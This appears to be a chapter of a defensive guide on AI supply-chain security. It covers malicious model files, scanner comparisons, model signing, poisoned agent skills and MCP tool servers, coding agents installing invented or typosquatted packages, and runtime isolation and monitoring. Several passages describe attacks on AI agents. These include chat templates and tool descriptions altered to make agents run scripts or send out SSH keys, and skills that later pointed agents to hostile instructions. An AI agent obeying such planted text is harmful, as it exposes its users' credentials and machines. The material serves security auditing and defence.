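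Some attackers simply ask the user to run a script. In spring 2026 a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the description of a real OpenAI model and told users to start it with `loader.py` or a batch file. On Windows, doing so installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of the site's trending list within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The attackers probably inflated both numbers, so they are not useful evidence of safety.

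### Formats that hold only numbers

The simplest protection against malicious pickle files is a format that contains no instructions. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 MB that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format for models on Hugging Face's site. Many repositories contain both a safetensors and a pickle version of the same model, so a team has to check that its program loads the safetensors version.

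Safetensors protects only the reading of the weights. The loading library also reads settings that describe the model, and it may handle them unsafely. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this flaw in NeMo and in two research libraries, one from Salesforce and one from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed settings from the model's files to a tool that creates objects by name. The tool accepted the name of any function, not just the expected classes, so a hostile settings file could run code even when the weights were in safetensors. The developers have fixed all three libraries, and Unit 42 knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

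A second data-only format, GGUF, is popular for running language models on personal computers. According to the Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a researcher called Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, attackers had added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that model software doesn't read. They had also changed the chat template, the text that model software wraps around each user message, so that the model began its answers with a command that would extract and start the hidden program.

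Loading or chatting with these two models did not infect the machine unless someone ran the command. The templates in the other three repositories were designed to make AI agents that can run commands download and run a script. A model file that runs no code when loaded can therefore still produce instructions that are dangerous to follow.

### Weights-only loading

When only a pickle is available, PyTorch can load it in weights-only mode, which has been the default since version 2.6. This mode limits the unpickler to a short list of functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild weights. Loading a file that refers to any other function raises an error.

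The short list also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that weights-only mode would refuse. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries get around the problem by turning the protection off. For example, the text-analysis library flair does this inside its own loading function, so users who rely on PyTorch's default don't get the protection.

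Weights-only mode has also had flaws. An April 2025 entry in the GitHub Advisory Database (2025) describes a critical one that let a file run code with the mode on. In January 2026, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) described a crafted file that could corrupt memory and possibly run code in this mode. Cherny reported a memory flaw in the same mode in December 2025, and PyTorch's security team closed the report as out of scope. Weights-only mode is still much safer than ordinary loading, but a team should keep PyTorch up to date and load unfamiliar files on a machine without credentials.

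### Fixing the version and checking the signature

A Hugging Face repository can change at any time, and a program that loads a model by name gets the newest version. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that the attackers published the first of the two GGUF models with the hidden Windows program on 14 November and the second two days later. Both already contained the malware but did not yet include instructions for users to start it. The attackers added the harmful chat template in an update on 26 November, and anyone whose program was set to load the earlier version would not have received it.

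With transformers, a team can fix the version by giving the full commit hash:

```
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-org/example-model",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    trust_remote_code=False,
    use_safetensors=True,
)
```

The last line makes loading fail if the repository has no safetensors file. The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or tag, but the publisher can move either. A team should also record each file's SHA-256 hash so that it can later detect changes to its stored copy.

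Pinning a repository to a fixed commit doesn't pin anything that its code downloads when it runs. In the custom code on Hugging Face, Siddiq and colleagues found 3,803 places where a program fetched something else from the site in a way that their analysis tool flagged as unsafe. The fake OpenAI model's loader read the address of its next stage from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository.

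A signature can show who published the files. OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, works for models of any format and size and can use Sigstore, as PyPI attestations do. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model specifies the identity they expect and the service that vouches for it, and the check should fail if someone else signed the model. This is especially useful when one team trains a model and another deploys it.

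NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. As with packages, an attacker who takes over a publisher can still sign a malicious file.

### Why lists of forbidden functions are incomplete

Most model scanners read a pickle without loading it and check the functions it names against a list of dangerous ones. This catches common malware, because many attackers use the obvious functions for running commands. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested two such scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, on 85 malicious models from an earlier collection, and each found 84.

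A blocklist of dangerous functions can never be complete, and an attacker needs only one that is not on it. A pickle can name any function that Python can import, including those in every installed library, and many ordinary functions can run code or load another file as part of their normal work.

A scanner can also misread the file, because it uses its own code to find the pickle inside a model archive. If that code differs from PyTorch's, the scanner may examine the wrong part or nothing at all. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious models, it missed nine. Five used functions missing from its list of unsafe ones, three loaded more code at run time, and ModelScan stopped reading one too early.

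Pradhan and colleagues hid payloads in 3,000 model files and ran five scanners on each. The scanners missed the payload in 7,280 of the 15,000 tests (48.5%). PickleScan and ModelScan missed all 3,000 files, while Fickling, which allows only a few known functions, missed none but also flagged 94% of the harmless models tested. Because the researchers designed the payloads to evade scanners, 48.5% is not the share of today's malware that gets through.

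### PickleBall allows only what a library needs

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, works from a list of permitted functions, and makes a separate list for each library. A genuine flair model, for example, should need only functions that flair uses to rebuild its models. PickleBall works these out from the library's source code, which the user already trusts:

1. The user names the library and the class of model that it should produce.
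2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns, and queues the types of that function's arguments for examination.
3. If not, it permits the class itself, and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
4. It repeats this for every class in the queue until none is left.
5. When the model loads, PickleBall takes the place of Python's pickle module and enforces the list.

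PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a pickle file may import and what it may call. For the flair library, it lets a pickle import 1,186 classes and functions but call only 62. If a file names something that isn't permitted, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This helps because many models contain training records that are no longer needed.

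Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for weights-only mode. The whole gain came from four libraries whose models weights-only mode could not load at all. Results for these four varied widely, with PickleBall loading 17 of 18 flair models but only 15 of 51 from the current version of Ultralytics, a popular image library. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to build a list for each library and slowed loading by a median of less than 2%.

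PickleBall's perfect score against malware is limited evidence, because nobody had written the 84 malicious models to get past it. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless. PickleBall also needs more work than a scanner, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before it could analyse them.

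### DITTO looks at how a function is used

A function's name often isn't enough to tell whether a file is malicious. Ultralytics models use Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, to find one of the model's own methods. Attackers can use `getattr` to reach dangerous functions, so scanners tend to flag both uses. Hugging Face flagged about a third of the pickle files it had scanned in Qin and colleagues' sample, labelling 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

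The tool DITTO starts the loading process of PyTorch or another framework, so it finds the same pickle the framework would. It then follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records what each instruction would have done. It keeps only the steps that involve unfamiliar functions, which on average make up about a tenth of the record's text. A language model then classifies these steps as looking like normal model loading or an attack.

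On 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO missed no malware and raised an average of seven false alarms (0.7%). It took 4.2 seconds per file, against about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses as the judge. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. Text planted in a file might also mislead the language model, and the researchers report only preliminary tests of this.

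The table gives the share of malicious files each tool missed, then the share of harmless files it wrongly flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | How it decides | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues (evasive malware) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 10.7% / 6.3% | 8.4% / 4.9% | 100% / 0% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and known-safe functions | Not tested | 0% / 28.7% | 100% / 0% |
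| Fickling | Short list of known-safe functions | Not tested | 1.2% / 99.5% | 0% / 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 47.6% / 0% | Not tested | 10.6% / 0% |
| Weights-only mode | PyTorch's list of permitted functions | 0% / 37.7% | Not tested | 32.0% / 1.8% |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 0% / 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Language model judges how functions are used | Not tested | 0% / 0.7% | Not tested |

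Qin and colleagues' figures cover only the files each tool managed to scan, and ModelScan failed to scan a fifth of the test files. PickleScan's two results probably differ because Qin and colleagues counted its milder warnings as alerts. Nobody has published a test of PickleBall or DITTO on Pradhan and colleagues' files, so the two tools' good scores are weak evidence that they would catch malware written to evade them.

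### Admitting an outside model

1. **Check the publisher.** Compare the repository's name letter by letter with the one on the developer's own site, and ignore download counts.
2. **Download one commit.** Use an isolated machine that holds no credentials, and record the commit and the hash of every file in the AI-BOM.
3. **Verify the signature** if the publisher provides one, against an identity obtained from somewhere other than the repository.
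4. **Keep only the files you need.** Choose safetensors where it exists, and delete any pickle copies.
5. **Review the code and settings.** Leave `trust_remote_code` off. If the model can't work without its own code, scan and read that code as you would a new package, and keep a reviewed copy.
6. **Convert any pickle that you can't avoid.** Scan it, load it in weights-only mode inside a sandbox with no network access, and save the weights as safetensors. If weights-only mode refuses the file, use a list made for that library, as PickleBall does, or choose another model.
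7. **Inspect GGUF files** for data after the end of the weights, and read the chat template. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, checks both without running the model.
8. **Serve the approved copy from an internal store.** Production machines should load it by hash and have no access to the public site. Repeat these steps for every new version.

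## Plugins, tool servers and coding agents that install packages

Some of the outside code in an AI system never appears in a `requirements.txt`. Developers connect AI assistants to tool servers, give them skills, add extensions to their editors, and install plugins in the software that serves models. These add-ons can run code, and many download further packages. In March, an editor plugin brought the malicious LiteLLM release onto Callum McMahon's laptop. Coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands, also choose and install packages.

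### What each kind of add-on can do

**Tool servers.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools, such as a database search. A tool server is a program that offers such tools, either from its operator's machines or locally on the user's computer. According to MCP's *Security Best Practices*, a local server has the same privileges as the application that starts it, so without a sandbox it can read whatever that application can.

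The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the names they publish under but leaves code scanning to others. Its *Moderation policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". A published entry can't change, but the code it points to usually comes from PyPI, npm or a container registry, and a start command that doesn't specify a version can install a newer release.

The operator of a remote server can change it at any time, including the tool descriptions that go into the model's prompt. *Why MCP security is different* describes a server that rewrites a description after the user has approved it, so that the model sends out the user's SSH key. It cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP applications don't ask for approval again when a description changes.

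**Agent skills.** A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, `SKILL.md`, and often some scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products now support it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The name and description of every installed skill go into the model's prompt at startup, even if nobody uses the skill. The full instructions load when the model selects the skill as relevant. If the instructions include running a script, the agent runs it and only the output enters the model's context.

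A skill usually gets all of the agent's permissions. The major marketplaces don't require a security review, and Snyk found that publishing on one of them, ClawHub, took only a `SKILL.md` file and a week-old GitHub account. Many programs that load skills automatically update to whatever is on the author's main branch. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that an update can ask for a new secret, such as an Amazon cloud key, without needing the user's approval.

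**Editor extensions.** An extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs with the editor's own permissions. It can read source code and keys, start programs and contact outside servers. Microsoft scans the extensions in its marketplace. By default, the editor updates installed extensions automatically. Choosing a familiar publisher gives limited protection. In March, TeamPCP altered the extensions of the security company Checkmarx.

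**Serving plugins.** vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, accepts plugins that add models or hardware support. According to Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin*, vLLM scans all installed packages for registered plugins when it starts, and runs them in every worker process before the model loads. A transitive dependency can therefore register a plugin that the operator never chose and run alongside the weights and users' prompts. No central body reviews these plugins, but they come from PyPI or GitHub like other packages, so an ordinary lockfile covers them.

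vLLM loads every plugin it finds unless the operator sets `VLLM_PLUGINS` to a list of permitted names. Plugins that add web addresses to the server are an exception and load only if the list names them. The list is worth setting, but it matches the name a plugin gives itself, so a hostile package could reuse a permitted one. It also does nothing against a startup hook.

### Why a clean review may prove nothing

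A reviewer can examine only what an add-on contains that day. Many add-ons refer to code or text stored elsewhere, which someone can change after the review. In January 2026 the security company SafeDep demonstrated this with a skill that passes review honestly, because there is nothing malicious to find. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes the attack:

1. The attacker publishes a skill that formats code. Its instructions direct the agent to run `uv run scripts/helper.py` on the user's file.
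2. The script names one dependency, `halo4`, without a version.
3. A reviewer reads the instructions, the script and the current `halo4`, and finds nothing wrong.
4. When the agent runs the script, uv creates a temporary environment and downloads the newest `halo4`.
5. The attacker publishes a malicious `halo4`. A later run installs it and executes it with the agent's permissions, although no file in the skill has changed.

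The dependency is easy to overlook because it sits in comments at the top of the script:

```
# /// script
# dependencies = ["halo4"]
# ///
```

SafeDep demonstrated the mechanism without releasing a malicious `halo4` or attacking real users. A cooldown would only postpone the attack, because `halo4` belongs to the attacker and has few other users who might notice a bad release.

A lockfile closes the gap. The reviewer can create one for a single script:

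```
uv lock --script scripts/helper.py
```

The lockfile covers `halo4` and everything it needs. Suppose `halo4` was at version 0.1 on the day of the review and the attacker later publishes a malicious 0.2. Without the lockfile, uv would install 0.2 instead of the version the reviewer examined. Writing `halo4==0.1` in the script is weaker than using a lockfile, because the attacker can put the malicious code in a package that `halo4` depends on.

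The lockfile works only if the reviewer creates it and also pins the skill's version. Otherwise the author can replace both the script and the lockfile in the next update.

Lockfiles don't cover text that a skill reads from the internet. Li and colleagues describe a test from June 2026 in which researchers at Air Security published a skill with harmless files that sent agents to a documentation page. After the skill had passed review and gained users, the researchers put hostile instructions on the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the scanners they had run on the skill found a problem. The same group examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) relied on outside instructions that could change in this way. An auditor should treat a web address in a skill as an unpinned dependency and replace it with a copy of the page in the skill's folder.

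### Nineteen ways to attack through a skill

Li and colleagues combined public reports with their own analysis of the format to produce a list of 19 attack scenarios in seven categories.

| Category | Scenarios | Example | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | 5 | A skill's name resembles that of a popular one | ClawHavoc, early 2026: at least 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts |
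| Consent abuse | 3 | The author changes a skill after the user approves it | Air Security's test |
| Prompt injection | 2 | The skill, or a page it reads, contains hostile instructions | Air Security's test |
| Code execution | 3 | A bundled script runs harmful commands | Researchers' GIF converter that installed ransomware, December 2025 |
| Data theft | 3 | The skill sends out keys or source code | Campaign on the skills.sh marketplace, July 2026 |
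| Persistence | 2 | The skill edits files that guide the agent in later sessions | Two flaws in Claude Code, since fixed |
| Spread between agents | 1 | A compromised agent passes hostile instructions to others | None involving skills |

The evidence is uneven. Three of the 19 scenarios are supported only by reasoning about the design. Of the seven incidents that Li and colleagues examine, only ClawHavoc and the July campaign were attacks by criminals. The other five were demonstrations by researchers or flaws they reported.

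The scale of the July campaign is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report more than 1.7 million installations, but The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* explains that this figure counts total downloads of one family of skills, not separate victims. The attackers copied real skills under similar names and waited for downloads to build up before making them steal credentials. The marketplace and code hosts removed the skills within twelve hours of a warning, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines.

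Li and colleagues also cite a study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills, a figure that includes carelessly written skills as well as malicious ones. They say the study scanned 42,447 skills, but according to SafeDep it collected that many and analysed 31,132.

Nine of the 19 scenarios, including the `halo4` attack, are judged fixable within the current format. Eight need a change to the format, mostly because a user's approval applies to a skill's name rather than a particular version, or because nothing forces a skill to stay within its declared purpose. The last two, hostile instructions written into a skill and copies that survive its removal, have no known fix.

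Skills can list the tools they use in a field called `allowed-tools`, but auditors shouldn't rely on it to restrict a skill to those tools. Claude Code reads the field, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. *Skills registry threat models* adds that some programs treat the listed tools as already approved, so a skill can use the field to avoid a permission prompt.

### Agents that follow the README

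A person who types `pip install` may notice a misspelled name or a strange web address. Coding agents often install packages without a person checking these details first, because many users let them run commands automatically.

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested what coding agents do when an attacker has edited only a project's setup files. They asked nine combinations of model and harness (the software that runs a model's commands) to set up a project and install its dependencies. The agents caught obvious misspellings such as `tranformers` in nearly every run, but some installed `azurecore` in place of `azure-core`. Nearly all the agents installed packages from an untrusted server when the setup files named one.

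Changing the harness could matter more than changing the model. In one scenario, an agent caught an untrusted server in all 10 runs, but in only 9 of 30 after the researchers changed the harness but kept the model. A company therefore can't assume that a test result for one coding tool applies to another that uses the same model.

The server weakness is serious because dependency confusion works the same way. An agent that copies `--extra-index-url` from a README into its install command can bypass a company's private mirror, even if pip is configured to use that mirror.

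### Package names that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, a technique known as slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 named packages that did not exist. He reused the prompts from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, collected 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript, and checked the package names against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist when the models named them. The 2024 averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. For all five models, the rate was higher in Python than in JavaScript.

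All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registers one of them can reach users of several AI companies. Few attackers seem to have registered invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 gained a real package within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the others. At present, an invented name is much more likely to cause a failed install than an infection. At least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

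These rates come from models answering questions without access to a registry. An agent that can search PyPI may make fewer mistakes, and smaller models may make more. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package names as suspicious. About half of these, or 11% of all the names, did not exist. The rest existed but had suspicious details. One was `skimage`, the import name of scikit-image but a different package on PyPI.

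Checking that a package name exists therefore doesn't help once an attacker has registered it. Attackers may not have to wait for a model to make a mistake. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trust Me, Import This* that a malicious skill can steer a coding agent towards a package the attacker chose.

### YUL checks what an agent declares

Models also suggest old version numbers from their training data. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built YUL, a tool that catches these and invented package names before they reach a project. YUL is a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point whether or not the model calls it.

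1. The agent tries to save a file that lists dependencies, or to run an install command that names a version.
2. YUL looks up each package in its registry.
3. If a package doesn't exist, or the requested versions exclude the newest release, YUL blocks the action and returns a message. For example, it may ask for numpy 2.5.4 in place of 1.26.4.
4. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check.

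The researchers gave two agents 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems, and ran every task three times with YUL and three times without. The table includes only the runs in which the agent declared the package the task required.

| | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version, without YUL | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
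| GitHub Actions only | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) only | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| PyPI only | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| Outdated versions corrected by YUL | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

GitHub Actions account for more than half of the problem. Without them, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated Python package, because they used commands that fetch the newest release or wrote open-ended version ranges.

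YUL's best result for supply-chain security is in GitHub Actions, where movable tags such as `v4` were the weakness behind the Trivy attack. In every corrected run, the agent replaced the movable tag with the commit hash that YUL supplied.

In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek's reasoning raised the possibility that YUL's message was an attack, because the message named releases newer than the model's training data. This caused two of YUL's five failures. It did not happen with Opus, probably because Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, while OpenCode presents it as an error.

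The larger problem is that YUL requires the newest release, even when a cooldown would block it. At noon UTC on 24 March, YUL would have rejected an uncompromised older version of LiteLLM and required the malicious 1.82.8. It also accepts open-ended version ranges, and many projects installed that release through such ranges. A company could avoid the first problem by changing the lookup to return the newest release older than its cooldown period.

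Bagmar and Saraf built a hook that examines the name, source and version in an install command before pip runs. It caught 10 of their 11 scenarios. The hook complements YUL, which doesn't check which server a package comes from but does check files that an agent edits directly.

### An auditor's checklist

1. **Keep one approved list.** Include tool servers, skills, editor extensions and serving plugins, with an owner for each. Compare it with the settings files and skill folders on real machines. Set `VLLM_PLUGINS` on every vLLM server, and make agents install packages only through the company's mirror.
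2. **Fix every version.** Store a reviewed copy of each skill under its commit hash, with a lockfile for its scripts. Name an exact version in each tool server's start command, or a digest for a container image, and turn off automatic updates. Require a person to approve lockfile changes, because, as *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) warns, an agent asked to fix a failed build may regenerate the lockfile with fresh versions.
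3. **Narrow the permissions.** Give each agent only the folders and commands its task needs. Make the files that hold its settings and standing instructions read-only, so that a skill can't change later sessions. Block source distributions with `--only-binary :all:`, which *Package security defenses for AI agents* (2026) recommends as a default.
4. **Separate the credentials.** Give agents their own accounts with few rights and short-lived tokens, never a developer's login like the one behind LiteLLM's October attack.
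5. **Log every install an agent makes.** Record the package, version, hash, server and command, along with the task or skill that led to it. Keep the log outside the agent's reach, for instance on the mirror. In a February 2026 test by the security company Mitiga, a skill copied a whole codebase and left the agent's own audit log empty.

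## Limiting and watching what packages do at run time

A malicious package can pass every earlier check. An attacker who takes over a trusted project can get a valid signature for a bad release, keep its malicious code inactive until cooldowns expire, and hide that code from scanners. Once installed, the package has the same permissions as the program that loads it, so the damage depends on what that program can read and which network addresses it can reach.

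To reduce this damage, a team can install packages on machines that hold no secrets, run programs with narrow, short-lived credentials, block outgoing connections except to approved addresses, and record what each process does. The first three help even if nobody recognises the package as malicious.

### Installing where there is nothing to steal

Many pipelines install packages, run tests and publish the result in a single job, so every package and tool in that job can read the publishing token. This is how the Trivy scanner could leak LiteLLM's token in March. A safer build uses three jobs, each on a fresh machine:

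1. The first job downloads the wheels listed in the lockfile. It can reach the company's package mirror and nothing else, and it holds no keys.
2. The second job has no network connection. It installs the wheels, starts Python, runs the tests and saves a container image.
3. The third job holds the credential for uploading the image. It checks the image's hash and uploads it without running any of the packages inside.

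The second job also triggers any startup hook. Because the job has no network, any attempt by the hook to contact an outside server fails and leaves a record.

*EffGen* (2026), a framework for AI agents, runs untrusted code in a container like this, with no network access, a read-only file system, none of Linux's special privileges, and at most 100 processes and 256 megabytes of memory. An install job would need a writable folder and more memory, but the process limit is worth copying. It would have held the March malware to 100 processes, instead of the 11,000 that overwhelmed Callum McMahon's laptop.

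Building an image without secrets doesn't make the image safe, because a startup hook inside it will run again in production. Removing secrets from the build also gives little protection against an attacker who controls the pipeline. LiteLLM moved to isolated build environments after March, but the October attacker changed where the pipeline fetched its source code.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

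For each credential, an auditor should ask what it permits, how long it lasts and what other secrets it can fetch. A training job might get its credentials like this:

1. The cluster gives the job its own identity, separate from the engineer who started it.
2. The job exchanges that identity for a storage credential that expires after an hour, and renews it automatically.
3. The credential lets the job read one dataset and add files to one checkpoint folder. It does not let the job delete or overwrite anything.
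4. The job gets no Kubernetes token unless it needs one. The March payload used such tokens to spread through clusters, and setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the default one out of the container.

The secrets a process can fetch on demand are easy to forget. Datadog Security Labs advises victims of the March attack to consider what the infected process could have fetched, for instance from Amazon's Secrets Manager, as well as what was on the machine. A job that can list a company's secret store effectively has access to everything in it.

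Short credential lifetimes would have helped in October, because a one-hour credential would probably have expired before the attackers began testing the stolen AWS keys. But they don't protect against malware that is still running. According to Singh, the October backdoor was designed to rerun the credential stealer every hour, so it could have collected each renewed credential. ITmedia reports that the stealer could also check whether AWS keys worked and which accounts they belonged to, so an attacker could automate the next step too.

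Keys for model providers are harder to limit because many do not expire. A company can still issue a separate key for each application and set a spending limit on it.

### Blocking connections that are not on a list

Egress control restricts which outside addresses a process can contact. To be effective, it has to be enforced from outside the container, because malware can ignore a proxy setting in its own environment.

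1. A firewall drops all outgoing traffic from the container except to an internal proxy and an internal name server.
2. When a program asks for an outside address, the proxy compares the name with the list and either opens the connection or refuses it.
3. The name server also answers only for listed names. Otherwise malware can hide data in name lookups, as the fake `torchtriton` package did in 2022.
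4. Each refusal goes into a log and raises an alert, since a program that suddenly wants a new address may be infected.

The list should contain exact names. A rule that accepts any name containing "litellm" would have allowed both `models.litellm.cloud`, which received the stolen data in March, and `www.litellm.dev`, which received it in October.

Most connections are encrypted, so unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can read the name of the site but not the page or account. It can distinguish `github.com` from `www.litellm.dev`, but not one GitHub repository from another.

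### Three kinds of recording

**Python audit hooks.** An audit hook is a function that Python calls when a program performs certain actions, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. The hook can log the action, stop it or end the process. *PEP 578*, the proposal that introduced audit hooks, explains that they are not a sandbox. Python's *gh-87604*, a 2022 documentation change, warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python code.

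The documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Built-in security subsystem*, recommends adding security hooks from C before Python starts. A C hook is also faster but needs a custom build of Python, according to *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (zooba and christianheimes, 2019).

A hook that an application adds in its own code starts too late, because a malicious startup hook has already run. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs scripts written by AI agents, starts its monitor earlier by loading it from its own `.pth` file in a read-only `site-packages`. But Python has traditionally read these files in alphabetical order, so `cook.pth` from the October release would have run before a monitor loaded from `monitor.pth`.

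**Kernel monitoring with eBPF.** To open a file, start a process or use the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. eBPF is a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, where they can record each system call and its arguments. It covers compiled code and other languages, which Python's hooks largely miss. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, add that the monitored process can't see eBPF monitoring, though it can see some older tracing tools.

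**Container and cloud logs** record actions outside the process, such as name lookups, requests to Kubernetes and the use of cloud credentials. Datadog Security Labs' searches for the March attack match requests to AWS or Kubernetes secret stores from `Python-urllib`, the default name for Python's basic web library. A company's own software usually contacts these services through a dedicated library with a different name.

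The table shows what each would record if a startup hook read an SSH key and sent it out. The Python events come from the Python documentation's *Audit events table*.

| Step | Python audit hook | eBPF | Container and cloud logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python runs the startup hook | `exec`, then `import` | `openat` on the `.pth` file | At most, a container start |
| The hook reads `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | `open`, with the path | `openat`, then `read` | Nothing |
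| It looks up the server's name | `socket.getaddrinfo` | Traffic to the name server | The name, in the DNS log |
| It connects | `socket.connect` | `connect`, with address and port | An allowed or refused connection, in the proxy log |
| It sends the key | `http.client.send`, if it uses that library | `sendto` or `write`, with the number of bytes | The amount sent |
| The attacker uses a stolen cloud key elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing | The action and the caller's address |

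The sequence of events in the table reveals the hook. No event is suspicious by itself, since Git reads SSH keys and most AI software opens connections.

Recording what packages do is also better than waiting for visible trouble. *QUT-DV25* (2025) is a dataset of recordings from 14,271 Python packages, 7,127 of them malicious. Of the malicious packages, 6,864 (96%) behaved normally enough during installation to fall in the same category as ordinary packages. Only 27 froze, looped or shut down the machine, while harmless packages did so 37 times.

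### Two example policies

A training job might read documents from one store and save checkpoints to another, and a model gateway might pass requests to six outside providers.

| | Training job | Model gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | The data store, the checkpoint store and the job's other machines | The exact API addresses of the six providers, and the gateway's own database |
| Credentials | One-hour storage credential, as above | One key per provider with a spending limit, and a login for its own database only |
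| Files | Read-only packages, no home directory, no SSH keys | The same |
| New programs | Python only | None after startup |
| Alert on | Any refused connection, any unfamiliar program | The same, and any process other than the server that reads the database |

The startup hook in the October LiteLLM release runs under either policy. It finds little on the training machine except the storage credential, but on the gateway it finds the provider keys and may also read those stored in the database, which the gateway must be able to reach. It then tries to post everything to `www.litellm.dev`. Neither list contains that name, so the proxy refuses the connection and raises an alert.

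The backdoor also fails under both policies, because neither allows access to GitHub, where it looks up the name of its server. Even if one did, the backdoor could not fetch code from that server unless the policy also listed the server.

**Hades** is malware that spread in 2026 through bioinformatics packages and fake AI packages. According to SC Media, its first wave used a `.pth` startup hook to download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and then ran a JavaScript credential stealer. It uploaded what it stole to GitHub repositories.

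As written, the two policies stop Hades because GitHub isn't on either list. In practice, GitHub is often allowed because many training jobs fetch their code from it when they start. Bun's developers also publish its builds there, so if GitHub is allowed, Hades can probably use it both to fetch its tools and to send out the stolen data. The proxy would record this traffic, but it might not stand out in a job that always contacts GitHub.

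Attackers already plan for blocked connections. In March, the malicious Checkmarx code had the same fallback as the Trivy code, which was to put the stolen data in a new GitHub repository.

There are several ways to close this gap:

- **Take GitHub off the list.** The build job can put the code in the container image, or the company can keep an internal copy. This is the best fix.
- **List only the names the job needs.** Fetching code uses `github.com`, while programs that create repositories normally use `api.github.com`. Leaving out the second name stops the simplest uploads, though malware could still push data to an existing repository.
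- **Decrypt and filter.** A proxy that decrypts the traffic can permit only the company's own repositories. That proxy then sees every credential that passes through it, so it needs strong protection.
- **Control which programs run.** Neither workload has a reason to start Bun. eBPF would record the launch even for the versions of Hades that hid their trigger in a compiled extension.

The gateway has a similar weakness that no list of addresses can remove. An attacker with an account at one of the six providers could send stolen keys to that provider as an ordinary prompt and read them later in the account's history. Nothing in the published analyses suggests that the October payload did this. A company can prevent this attack by having the proxy add the provider keys to each request and discard any key the gateway sends. The gateway's process then holds no provider keys.

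### How often monitoring catches an attack

The best measurement of rules for individual packages comes from *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025), an eBPF tool for Go programs. It first runs a program under its normal workload and records which kinds of action each package takes, such as reading files or sending data. It then checks every system call against that record. To find the package responsible, it follows the chain of function calls that led to the system call.

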